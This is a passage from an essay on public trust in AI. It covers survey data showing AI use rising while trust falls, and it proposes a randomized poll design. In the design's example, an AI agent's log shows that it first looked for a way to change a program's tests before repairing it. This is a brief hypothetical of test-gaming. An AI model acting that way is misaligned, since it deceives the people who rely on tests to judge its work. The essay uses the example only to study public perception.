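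Gillespie and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 17 countries they surveyed in both 2022 and 2024. The share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%. The researchers suggest that people learned from experience about AI's limitations as well as its benefits. They questioned different people each year, so the figures show a broad trend but cannot show that using AI lowered anyone's trust.

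In the later survey, people who trusted AI more also tended to use it more (r = 0.48). This is compatible with overall use rising as trust falls. Suppose that enthusiasts in an office use AI daily and sceptics never do, and then the employer tells everyone to use it at least weekly. Use rises without anyone trusting AI more, and the enthusiasts still use it most.

This kind of pressure seems to be common, since half the employees in the study felt that they would be left behind if they did not use AI. People may also use a system without knowing that it involves AI. In the same study, 90% of respondents used social media, but 47% of respondents did not know that these platforms rely on AI. Others need not trust a system much because they check its output or use it only where a mistake would do little harm. But about two-thirds of employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating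 it, which may reflect trust, haste or indifference.

People can also find a product useful and still disapprove of it. In the ABC poll, respondents were evenly divided on whether AI was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally, but a clear majority thought it was bad for society.

Total AI use is an especially poor measure of how people react to a discovery. When Mestre switched from Claude to other companies' models, a survey asking whether he used AI would have recorded no change. A drop in use of one product after a disclosure would be more informative, if its price, quality and rivals had stayed about the same.

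### A question about method

Quinnipiac's March poll raised the possibility that AI could outperform humans at reading medical scans and asked whether people would rely on it. Newsmax reports that 81% still preferred a combination of human and AI input to AI alone. These answers are not evidence of doubts about integrity, since respondents may have expected two readers to make fewer mistakes than one. A better survey could apply the same approach to a system's method, by keeping the result fixed and changing only how the system got it.

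For example, a pollster could tell everyone that an AI agent had repaired a program and that the program now works. A random half would also learn from the agent's log that it had first looked for a way to change the tests. Everyone would then answer the same questions:

- How skilled is this agent at repairing programs?
- How honest is it about how it does its work?
- Would you let it repair another program without checking the result?
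- How honest is the company that made it?

With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error for a difference between the two halves would be about 4.4 percentage points. Because respondents are randomly assigned to read about the log, neither politics nor other news could easily explain a larger difference. The third question is about reliance, and the fourth would help distinguish trust in the agent from trust in its maker.

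An invented agent differs from a product that people have used for a year. To measure the effect of a real disclosure, a pollster would have to ask the same people the first three questions about a named system before the disclosure and again afterwards. The pollster would also have to ask whether they had heard how the system got its results, and then compare how much answers changed among those who had heard and those who had not. Measuring each person's change matters because people who follow AI news probably already differ from the rest.
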